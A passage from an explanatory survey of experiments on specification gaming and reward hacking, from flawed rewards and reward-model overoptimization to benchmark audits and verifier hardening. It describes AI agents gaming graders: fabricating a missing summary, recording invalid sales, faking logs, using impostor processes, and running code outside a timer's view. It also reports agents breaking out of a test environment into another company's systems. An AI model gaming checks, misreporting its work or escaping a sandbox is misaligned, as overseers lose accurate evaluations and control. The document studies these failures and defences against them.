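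Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repair method, which corrects a flawed reward using comparisons between runs, has the guarantee described earlier, and they also tested it on four simulated tasks whose rewards had known faults. The reward for pandemic policy ignored the political damage from lockdowns, so the agent kept strict rules even when few people were infected. The reward for insulin dosing prioritized lowering the cost of treatment over the patient's health. The traffic reward was based on average speed, and self-driving cars raised it by blocking an on-ramp so that other cars could not join the highway. In the fourth task, a toy garden, the agent could make the tomatoes look watered without watering them.

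When the reward and a preference disagree, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse run and leaves the better run's reward alone, on the assumption that most faulty rewards overvalue something. On all four tasks, it matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch, and it generally needed fewer comparisons. A flawed human reward evidently still contains a lot of useful information.

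Two facts limit how far this supports the specifier reading. The comparisons came from a simulation that used the true reward, so no human judge had to notice a blocked on-ramp or a badly treated patient. And when the researchers optimized the repaired rewards for longer, the traffic and pandemic agents held steady or improved. The insulin agent eventually got worse, as one would expect on the optimizer reading.

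### Rewards written by language models

Researchers already use machines to write rewards for robot simulations, much as LeCun proposed. In a typical system, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several rewards (eight at a time in Eureka). A learning algorithm trains an agent on each reward. The system keeps the best one and prompts the model to revise it using statistics from the training.

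*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, reports that rewards found this way typically score far higher on benchmarks than human-written ones. It also compares six such systems and 30 design choices. Only four of the choices clearly helped, which shows how unreliable expert intuition about them is. After trying just 24 configurations, the researchers found a combination that beat the earlier system it was built from, and an untuned variant of that combination outscored all six systems.

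Agents with high scores did not always behave well. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether the agent had done the task and whether it had done it as a person would expect. On a set of simple robot-arm tasks, their completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark score (0.78). The correlation was 0.36 for robots assisting patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Nine of 67 humanoid agents earned more than 75% of the available score, and the raters judged the behaviour of all nine unnatural. An agent trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

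The study is small, and its raters agreed less about naturalness than about completion. A robot that crosses the room with a frantic gait has still done its job if the goal was only to cross the room, but the pressure on the patient's arm is harder to excuse.

The benchmark scores for the humanoid tasks came from rewards that people had written, so the language models are not the obvious source of the problem. To check whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the trained agents. The loophole was therefore in the human-written measure, and nothing steered the automated search for better rewards away from it.

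A system that writes rewards still needs a way to judge which reward is best, and these systems use either a human-written score or another model's judgment. The researchers expect stronger reward-writing systems to widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the target. Replacing the score with a model that watches recordings brings back an older problem, which is that the evaluator may not see the outcome. During the study, such a model rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers had to render the clips again after people viewing them noticed.

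## Experiments that keep the specification and strengthen the optimizer

If specification gaming is a property of optimizers, a stronger optimizer should find exploits that a weaker one missed in the same specification. Motif's hallucinating NetHack agent looked like a case of this, but nobody had planned it as a test. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) planned one in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, writing nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks. They measured the agents' performance against a true reward for each task, which the agents never trained on.

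They measured optimizer strength mainly by the size of the neural network controlling the agent. Depending on the task, they varied the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Task | Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
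| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic policy | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No |
| Pandemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Atari game *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Atari game *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting, which the game's score doesn't include | No |
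| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |

In the traffic task, a self-driving car has to join a highway full of simulated human drivers, and the reward is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, the kind of exploit that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later fixed. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and all have to slow to 22 when the car merges. Merging gives an average speed of 22 metres per second. Parking on the ramp gives a higher average, $20\times25/21$, or 23.8, even though the passengers never arrive. All the networks were trained on the same reward, but only the larger ones settled on the higher-scoring behaviour.

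Pan and colleagues also strengthened the agents in three other ways. With a *Riverraid* reward that put too little weight on smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. This appears to be the same reward that stayed harmless as networks grew, so a flawed reward can be harmless under one way of strengthening the optimizer but harmful under another. In the traffic task, they rounded the car's acceleration less coarsely, which left the score roughly unchanged and lowered the true reward. Giving the pandemic agent more test results had a similar but slight effect.

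### How much the built-in faults can show

This is good evidence for the weak optimizer reading. It can't support the strong reading, that there is always a gap, because Pan and colleagues put the gaps there. Four of their nine faults also did no harm as the networks grew. When the *Riverraid* reward penalized shooting, for instance, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points for passing checkpoints, so the proxy and the true reward rose together. (Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game ran on, which is an excellent way to avoid shooting.)

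The insulin result depends on an unusual choice of goal. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, with insulin at \$0.32 per unit and emergency visits at \$1,350 each. Avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, but their extra insulin cost more than it saved, so by this goal they failed. In their own insulin task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treated health as the goal and the emphasis on cost as the fault, so the same behaviour could be gaming in one study and success in the other.

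The sudden drops are the most worrying part for a specifier, because a team that trained ever larger agents and watched the true reward could have seen steady results up to the size at which behaviour changed. Checking the proxy against the true reward beforehand would not have helped much either. In most of the tasks, the two were strongly and positively correlated early in training and somewhat less so at the end. Pan and colleagues also tested three automatic detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a small, trusted network. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

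### Over-optimizing a learned reward

In the traffic task, people chose the wrong quantity. People who specify rewards for language models often don't write a formula. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, much as Christiano and colleagues did for the simulated robot hand. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized harder against a reward model like this.

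Human judgments are expensive, so the team replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The team then optimized a language model against a small reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which means drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score from the small reward model.

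In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the model's answers from where they started. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and $d$ is its square root. The gold score, with the starting model at zero, follows

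$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the true quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. The best-of-$n$ formula was fitted on data up to $n=1{,}000$ and held when tested on samples of up to 60,000.

The formula shows how much a better reward model could raise the gold score. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d=2.5$, for a gain of 1.25. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so reaching this peak takes about 1,400 answers. If a better reward model halves $\beta$, the gain at the peak doubles to 2.5, and reaching it takes about 200 billion answers, far more than the team tested. Best-of-$n$ sampling is a gentle optimizer because each further step away from the starting model takes many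 times more samples. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, since its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models learned almost nothing. A specifier who uses a larger reward model or collects more comparisons can therefore move the turning point, though how far is harder to predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found an explicit law for the size of the reward model but not for the number of comparisons.

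### Where the fall comes from

If the proxy equals the true quality plus random noise, some loss is inevitable, because picking the highest proxy scores also picks lucky noise. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any gain on the proxy is real. With well-behaved noise, more optimization never lowers the true quality, but it raises it by less than the proxy score.

Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues think another effect was mainly responsible. As optimization continues, the language model produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's predictions for these answers can be badly wrong. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

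The experiment gave the specifier a judge that was always correct and consistent, and the gold score fell anyway. This supports the strong optimizer reading better than the work of Pan and colleagues, who built the faults in themselves. Here the gap between the learned score and the judge's came from learning a complicated judgment from a limited number of examples. Real judges can also be wrong, as when the fake grasp fooled people watching the robot hand, and Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves this problem out.

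Another of their results fits the optimizer reading less well. They trained language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model and expected the larger one to over-optimize sooner. Both reached their best gold score at almost the same distance from their starting points, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger model started out better and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but "stronger optimizer" can evidently mean either a longer search or a larger model, and here the larger model did not add to the harm done by searching longer against the same proxy.

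*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted it well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so here the weaker learners were more prone to the crude exploit.

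### A checker that reads only the last two digits

Much recent training of language models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program, rather than a learned reward, checks answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) presents a small example in which the program makes one kind of mistake.

A language model with half a billion parameters reads six digits and a table of rules, replaces each digit with a pair of digits, and writes out the resulting 12-digit answer. The verifier checks only the last pair. Every prompt also contains a hint that has the last pair right but an error earlier, so a model that copies the hint passes without solving the task. The researchers first showed the model examples of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning for 20 rounds and repeated this five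 times.

| On test problems | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the verifier accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers as a share of accepted ones | 56.2% | 97.8% |

Correctness would have risen to about 44% if training had made the model better at passing without changing the mix of accepted answers, but it collapsed because the mix changed. In a second version with different proportions of examples, correctness also fell, from 31.2% to 0.5%.

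This can happen even when an exploit scores no higher than honest work. Here, a copied hint and a correct answer both earned 1. Moya and colleagues explain the shift with two mechanisms. First, training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts in proportion to how often the model already does it, so hacking is reinforced more when hacks make up a larger share of the accepted answers. Second, the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make hacks more or less likely, depending on what the answers have in common.

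If $p$ is the share of answers accepted and $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, correctness is $p(1-q)$. Correctness falls whenever the loss from a rising $q$ outweighs the gain from a rising $p$. At the start of the digit experiment, each percentage-point increase in $p$ added 0.44 points of correctness, while each percentage-point increase in $q$ removed 0.70.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting point. Moya and colleagues show this in a simpler simulated problem, in which the learner makes one choice at a time and the verifier accepts two thirds of its choices at first. They kept the verifier and training method the same and varied the initial share of hacks among the accepted choices. At 10%, correctness rose throughout the experiment. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The Minecraft agents in OpenAI's Video PreTraining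 project likewise all had the same reward, and whether they gamed it depended on what they had learned beforehand.

The digit experiment shows how quickly reinforcement learning can make an existing trick dominant. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning discovers exploits, because the researchers taught the model to copy hints beforehand. The task is also tiny, and any reviewer of the verifier would notice the fault.

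Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, no analysis of the training record can show whether accepted answers are right, because every wrong answer that passes looks exactly like a right one. The specifier therefore needs some outside check. When the researchers revealed the truth about a quarter of the accepted answers, around 72 per run, and used this to correct the training, 95.2% of the final answers were correct.

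### Testing a model that has finished training

In all of these experiments, the optimizer trained on the flawed specification. In most recent tests of language models, outside researchers instead give a task with a loophole to a model that a company has already trained and released. The model's parameters are fixed by then, so its score on the task doesn't change them.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight such tests for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, the model has to summarize several articles, but the file for one article is empty, and the checking program only tests whether every answer is present and in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, read the checking program and made up a summary of the missing article. In another, the model plays a salesperson who can reach a quota only by recording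 an invalid sale. Two coding tests include a test case with a wrong expected output, so only an incorrect program can pass every case.

Every leading model in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often.

To find out what training contributes, the researchers compared four pairs of models with public parameters. In each pair, a developer had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. At those rates, a model that gamed 10% of the time before the extra training would game 13% to 27% of the time afterwards. The smallest increase came from a pair in which the first model had already learned from the written reasoning of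 other reasoning models.

On coding tests, gaming rose on average to four times its earlier rate, compared with a 43% increase on the other tests. Much of the reinforcement learning had used mathematics and coding problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the models may have gamed similar problems during training and continued to do so on the tests, or that training on honest reasoning also made them more likely to game. They could not distinguish the two explanations because they had no access to the leading models' training environments.

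The one documented link is Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code tailored to particular tests partly because its training had rewarded this. The behaviour was therefore partly a result of a faulty earlier specification, which Anthropic's staff could have repaired.

Part of the increase may also come from greater competence. In complicated settings, such as the one with the missing article, the models had trouble making any progress before the extra training, so they could not reach the point where gaming was possible.

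### Habit and search in the same answer

A released model's behaviour on a flawed test reflects both habits learned in earlier training, under specifications written by other people, and search during the test. A model that reasons at length can examine the scoring rule, consider several approaches and try again after a failure. A high rate of gaming could come from either the habits or the search.

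Changing how long a model reasons varies the search while keeping the model's habits fixed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied the reasoning allowance of six models, in some cases raising it from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of text of roughly a word or less). All six gamed more often with the larger allowance, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one test on which more reasoning reduced gaming. On the sales task, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

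This is the study's closest match to the first row of the predictions table, a stronger optimizer on an unchanged specification, and the effect is weak. More thinking can help a model find a loophole, but it can also lead the model to reconsider a shortcut it would otherwise have taken immediately.

Another result suggests that these models were not simply maximizing the score. The researchers told them not to use the exploit that each test was designed to detect, and left the scoring unchanged. An agent that only maximized the score would have ignored the instruction. Gaming fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed to begin with. It dropped to almost zero on the sales test but fell much less on the coding tests. Specifiers outside the laboratory could rarely name the exploit in advance, so such instructions probably reduce gaming less in practice.

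Whether a model exploits a loophole out of habit or through search affects who is to blame. Suppose 20 models could use a loophole in a test and only five do. The people who wrote the test left the same loophole for all 20 models, but the five differ from the rest in how their developers trained them. Those developers are specifiers too, and their faulty training environments may have mattered far more than the faulty test.

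### Twenty models on the same 25 scenarios

Gray Swan, an AI security company, makes nearly this comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The company ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and published the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives the figures for the Claude models and Grok.

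| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, on the same tasks with the same scoring. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models on the market and cheated least, so the gap can't be explained by stronger models cheating more, which is the explanation the optimizer reading would suggest. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, although the best open models trail the best closed ones. In 2022 Pan and colleagues expected gaming to become more pronounced as models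 grew unless someone took countermeasures, and the ranking suggests that some developers did.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is wider than specification gaming because it covers crossing a boundary to get a job done as well as tampering with the scorer. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a file that another team was still using. Some of the gap between models may therefore reflect how careful they are with other people's property.

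The scores don't show what the developers did differently. Known techniques include repairing training environments as exploits appear, giving automated judges detailed marking criteria, and adding text to training prompts to influence what a model learns from a hack (Nishimura-Gasparian et al.). A developer could also reward a model for admitting that it can't finish a task. Any of these could lower the cheating rate without making the model weaker, but outsiders can't see which techniques each company used or how much effort it made.

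Greater ability could also lower the rate of cheating by itself. A strong model has less reason to cheat if it can find an honest solution, as in the toy model, where better honest work eventually beats cheating. To separate this effect from the developers' efforts, Gray Swan would need to report how often each model completed the task properly and include tasks that no model can complete. Google's three models have different rates, so the developer alone doesn't determine the rate.

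### The same model can cheat rarely or nearly always

A low rate on 25 scenarios may not carry over to other work. OpenAI made the model with the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list, but in July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents did not necessarily run on that model. That month, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

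Agents also cheat more when they see other agents cheat successfully. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which is a poor way to maximize a score and suggests that they weren't only responding to evidence of a hole in the verifier.

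The cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Nobody retrained the models in any of these experiments, so their behaviour changed almost completely while their parameters stayed the same. Any single cheating rate for a released model therefore describes the model in a particular setting, which includes what it has just read.

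Isolating the effect of optimizer strength in language models would take a developer's cooperation. The developer would have to train models of several sizes in the same environments, with the same rules about cheating, and test all of them on loopholes that were not in training. The four pairs of open models come closest, but they differ in how much reinforcement learning they received, which changes both their ability and how they tend to behave.

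## Experiments that keep the agent and improve the specification

Improving the specification without changing the agent should bring gaming close to zero on the specifier reading, but gaming should level off sooner on the strong optimizer reading. Thaman (2026) ran a simple version of this test in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Thirteen language models cleaned data, searched logs, sped up programs and rebuilt damaged datasets inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Their instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. A grader recomputed each result on hidden data, and a separate program searched the log of each run for exploits, such as edits to a grading script.

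The baseline environment copied common practice, such as keeping the grader's files beside the task's input files, and Thaman planted no extra loopholes in it. In one log-searching task, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers there and copied them. When Thaman removed the file, o3 did the search honestly. The table shows the share of runs with an exploit, averaged over all the models, for four repairs on their own and together.

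| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in the intermediate files | 5.2% |
| A check on each intermediate step | 4.4% |
| Grader's files out of the agent's reach | 4.1% |
| Grader isolated, with strict rules on the format of answers | 3.8% |
| All four repairs | 0.8% |

The models completed 83.2% of the tasks correctly before the repairs and 82.8% after, so blocking exploits did not noticeably hinder honest work. Thaman describes the repairs as technically straightforward but rare in public benchmarks, as one would expect under the specifier reading.

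No single repair removed even half of the exploits, probably in part because an agent often has several shortcuts and takes another when one is closed. A specifier who tried one repair and saw a modest improvement could wrongly conclude that gaming is hard to prevent.

The 0.8% is probably too low, because the detection program recognizes only the kinds of exploit that Thaman anticipated, and the repairs target the same kinds. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks without adding new ways to cheat. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard versions. Thaman expects hardening environments against exploits to bring diminishing returns unless evaluators keep improving them as models improve.

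### How many published tasks have openings

Most agent benchmarks have not had even these simple repairs. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 command-line agent tasks from five collections in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They gave three leading models each task's instructions, but not the verifier's code, and told them to pass without doing the work. The models passed 4,848 times, and a language-model judge classified 75% of those passes as exploits. At least one exploit worked on 323 tasks, or 16%.

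Many of the loopholes are easy to understand afterwards. In one task, agents had to write a script that diagnoses disks from their diagnostic data. One agent's script ignored the data and looked at the names of the test files, which contained words such as "healthy" and "failing". The verifier accepted its reports.

Four months later, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) published a second audit in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They found openings in 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. The two audits differ most on Terminal Bench 2.0, a popular test of leading models, where the first found openings in 13 of 89 tasks and the second found them in 47.

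It would be a mistake to conclude that the benchmarks got worse or the attackers got better. Both audits used the same three attacking models and found the same number of exploits, 3,632, and all six authors of the June paper also worked on the October one. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, had already released a dataset with the same number of exploits in April and counted 331 tasks. The June and October papers agree on 238 tasks from one collection, SETA, and differ only over the Terminal Bench family, where they count 85 and 171. Those collections overlap, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers matched duplicate tasks. The two audits are best read as one set of attacks with an uncertain count. For Terminal Bench 2.0, the answer lies somewhere between one task in seven and one in two. (Its maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community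 review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026).)

Any such count also depends on which model looks for the exploits. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write incorrect fixes that would still pass the tests for 49 real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the bugs, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% with the same tests and prompt. Both models had seen the start of the correct fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%.

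Rajan counted a patch as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the correct repair when both ran. Without that check, the older model's exploit rate would have been 28.6%, because the correct repairs it submitted for three of the bugs would have counted as exploits. A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong, either. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions, the newer model's rate fell to 21.8%.

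In all these audits the researchers told the agents to cheat, so the rates measure how often the tasks left an opening to cheat, not how inclined the agents were to do so. They can't be compared directly with Thaman's 6.5%. A model that seldom cheats, like the best on Gray Swan's list, would leave most of these openings unused.

### An attacker, a repairer and a validator

Zeng and colleagues then asked whether a weaker model could repair verifiers well enough to resist stronger models. This matters because specifiers have to write tests now for models that don't exist yet.

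The method first separates the verifier from the agent. In many benchmarks, the verifier runs in the same environment where the agent worked, so the agent can tamper with the tools the verifier relies on. To prevent this, a program runs a known correct solution, lists the files it changes, and sets up a fresh environment for the verifier. Only the listed files pass from the agent to the verifier. The list is broad at first, and later repairs can shorten it.

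Then a loop of up to 15 rounds begins. On most tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna plays both the attacker and the repairer.

1. The attacker reads the task, the verifier's code and the list of files, and gets up to three tries at earning full marks without doing the task.
2. A judge, also a language model, decides whether a successful try was an exploit or honest work.
3. The repairer studies the exploit and some honest solutions, then changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of files.
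4. Validation has three parts. A reviewer rejects repairs that weaken or hide the tests. A program re-runs every stored honest solution. Finally, a fresh model tries to solve the task honestly from the instructions alone.
5. If the repair passes, the next attack targets the repaired version. If it fails, the repairer learns why and tries again.

One task illustrates the loop. The agent has to fix a program that shuts down other programs by first asking them to stop, then forcing any that keep running. The original verifier read log entries, which the attacker faked, so the repairer made the verifier watch the running programs. One test program was meant to ignore the request to stop. The attacker altered it to stop when asked, and the repairer added a check that it kept running until the deadline. The next two attacks used impostor programs, and two more repairs checked the programs' behaviour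 more closely and locked the originals. The attacker then failed three times in a row and the loop stopped. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, succeeded in all three of its attacks on the original verifier and failed in all three on the repaired one, but could still solve the task honestly every time.

This partly supports both readings. New exploits replaced old ones, as the strong optimizer reading predicts, but no new ones appeared after four repairs.

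The loop can stop before the exploits run out. In a task about speeding up a calculation on a graphics processor, the loop made five repairs, its attacker failed three times, and the loop marked the verifier as robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit, running the calculation on a part of the computer that the timer did not cover. When the loop stops, it shows only that this attacker found nothing more with this budget.

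### What fifteen rounds bought

To measure the overall effect, Zeng and colleagues had Opus 5 attack 102 Terminal Bench tasks three times each, at several stages of the hardening. It received no help in one condition and could read the current verifier in another. They also had it attempt every task honestly. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Stage | Attacks without help | Attacks by a model that could read the verifier | Honest attempts |
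|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separation only (round 0) | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Round 2 | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Round 5 | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| Round 10 | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Round 15 | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The starting rates are high partly because the team chose tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the rates don't measure how common such tasks are.

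The early rounds helped most. Against a model that could read the verifier, the first two rounds cut the success rate by about 10 percentage points each, and the last five by less than one point each. Reaching zero would take 80 more rounds even if the pace stopped slowing. Against a model without help, almost nothing changed after round 5. The whole process cost about \$1.45 per task in model fees, excluding some smaller costs such as the judge's.

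The remaining exploits are concentrated in a few tasks. If the 12.1% success rate were spread evenly, three attempts would break about 32% of the tasks at least once. They broke only 17.6%, or 18 of the 102, and roughly two thirds of the attempts on those 18 succeeded. This makes the remaining problems easier for a specifier to fix than the average suggests, because a task that is exploited repeatedly is easy to spot and remove. Across all three benchmarks that the team hardened, Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without help, and 201 of them resisted all three attempts after hardening.

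Repeated attack and repair also did better than one large repair. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then repaired the verifier once, with validation. A model that could read the verifier still had an attack success rate of 83.3%, compared with 63.1% after repeated attack and repair. The single repair also used far less computing, about \$0.24 per task, so some of the advantage of repeated repair may come from extra spending.

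### What the attacker knows

The table's two attack columns come from the same model and the same verifiers. At round 15, the model succeeded five times as often when it could read the verifier. Separation more than halved the success of unaided attacks, but it barely reduced success when the model could see what the verifier still accepted.

Being able to read the verifier could matter more than an attacker's ability. On the original tasks, without help, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23.2% of attacks and Opus 5 in 69.9%. On the hardened tasks, Gemini succeeded 40.2% of the time with access to the verifier, while Opus 5 succeeded 12.1% of the time without it. The repairs also depended on this access. When Zeng and colleagues stopped Luna from reading the verifier during the loop, an Opus 5 attacker that could read it still exploited the result in 91.2% of its attacks.

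The team also gave Opus 5 a list of eight published exploit patterns. The list raised its success rate on the original tasks to 95.4%, but cut it by more than half, to 5.2%, on the hardened tasks, where the patterns were out of date.

The contrast is even larger on KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast programs for graphics processors. Hardening cut Opus 5's success rate without help from 93.1% to zero, as the specifier reading predicts. When the model could see the verifier, its success rate fell only from 98.1% to 81.1%.

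So a modest effort closes most of the openings an agent would stumble on, and the remainder depends heavily on what the agent knows about its verifier. The levelling off supports the strong optimizer reading less than it seems to, because the attacker in the loop was a fixed, fairly weak model. A stronger attacker, or a person who knew the task well, might have found and closed more openings.

It is also uncertain which column applies to a real specification. Zhong and colleagues argue that an agent in an evaluation or a training run normally sees only the task, so the lower rates would apply. But an agent in training tries many times and can learn something about what the verifier accepts from the reward it receives each time. The verifiers of public benchmarks are also public, so a later model may have seen them in its training data.

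### Honest work that a repaired verifier rejects

A verifier that rejects every answer, which Skalse and colleagues call a trivial reward, can't be exploited but is useless. Experiments therefore need to measure both the exploits each repair blocks and the honest work it still accepts.

Zhong and colleagues produced a trivial verifier by accident. In their version of the loop for KernelBench, a repair counted as safe if one reference solution still passed. The reference solution never used the standard method by which most honest solutions submit their code, so the check did not stop the repairer from blocking that method along with the exploits. The final verifier rejected every attack, but also every honest solution by two strong models. The team then had a model relax two of the defences. Honest success returned to 98% for one of the strong models and 92% for the other, and the attacks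 still failed. In this case the conflict between security and fairness came from a careless check and was easy to fix.

On Terminal Bench the conflict was harder to remove. Zhong's team had a language model attempt each repaired task honestly, yet the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. The success rate of unaided attacks fell from 39.2% to 16.7%. In one task about debugging a statistical model, the repairer added tests that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. These tests stopped agents from faking the result, but they also rejected honest solutions that added a common technique for preventing overfitting.

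Zeng and colleagues measured the tradeoff between blocking attacks and preserving honest success by removing their three validation checks. Opus 5's success rate with the verifier in view fell to 57.5% without the checks and 63.1% with them, while honest success fell to 71.2% without them and 91.2% with them. Removing the checks therefore blocked under 6 more points of attacks but lost 20 points of honest success. With the checks, honest success on Terminal Bench stayed within about two points of its original level, but on the automatically generated SETA tasks it dropped by 5 points for Opus 5 and 8 for Gemini.

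Rajan's results explain why validation matters so much. A language model wrote 111 new tests to block known exploits. Of the 105 that gave a clear pass or fail when run on the correct repair of the bug, 61.9% failed. One failing test had a wrong import path, and another required the opposite of the documented behaviour. An AI judge reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Eight tasks are too few for a reliable rate, but the gap is large. A specifier who relies on AI repairs without running the tests may believe that a verifier is much better than it is.

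For some tasks, no change to the verifier can help. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a Terminal Bench task that requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the test environment, a securely deleted file looks the same as an ordinary deleted one, so the specifier would have to rebuild the environment to let the verifier observe the disk. As with the single camera that made a fake grasp look real, the problem is what the verifier can observe.

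### Repairs during training

The models in these experiments had finished training before anyone repaired a verifier. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) kept the starting model and learning algorithm the same and varied what happened to the specification during training.

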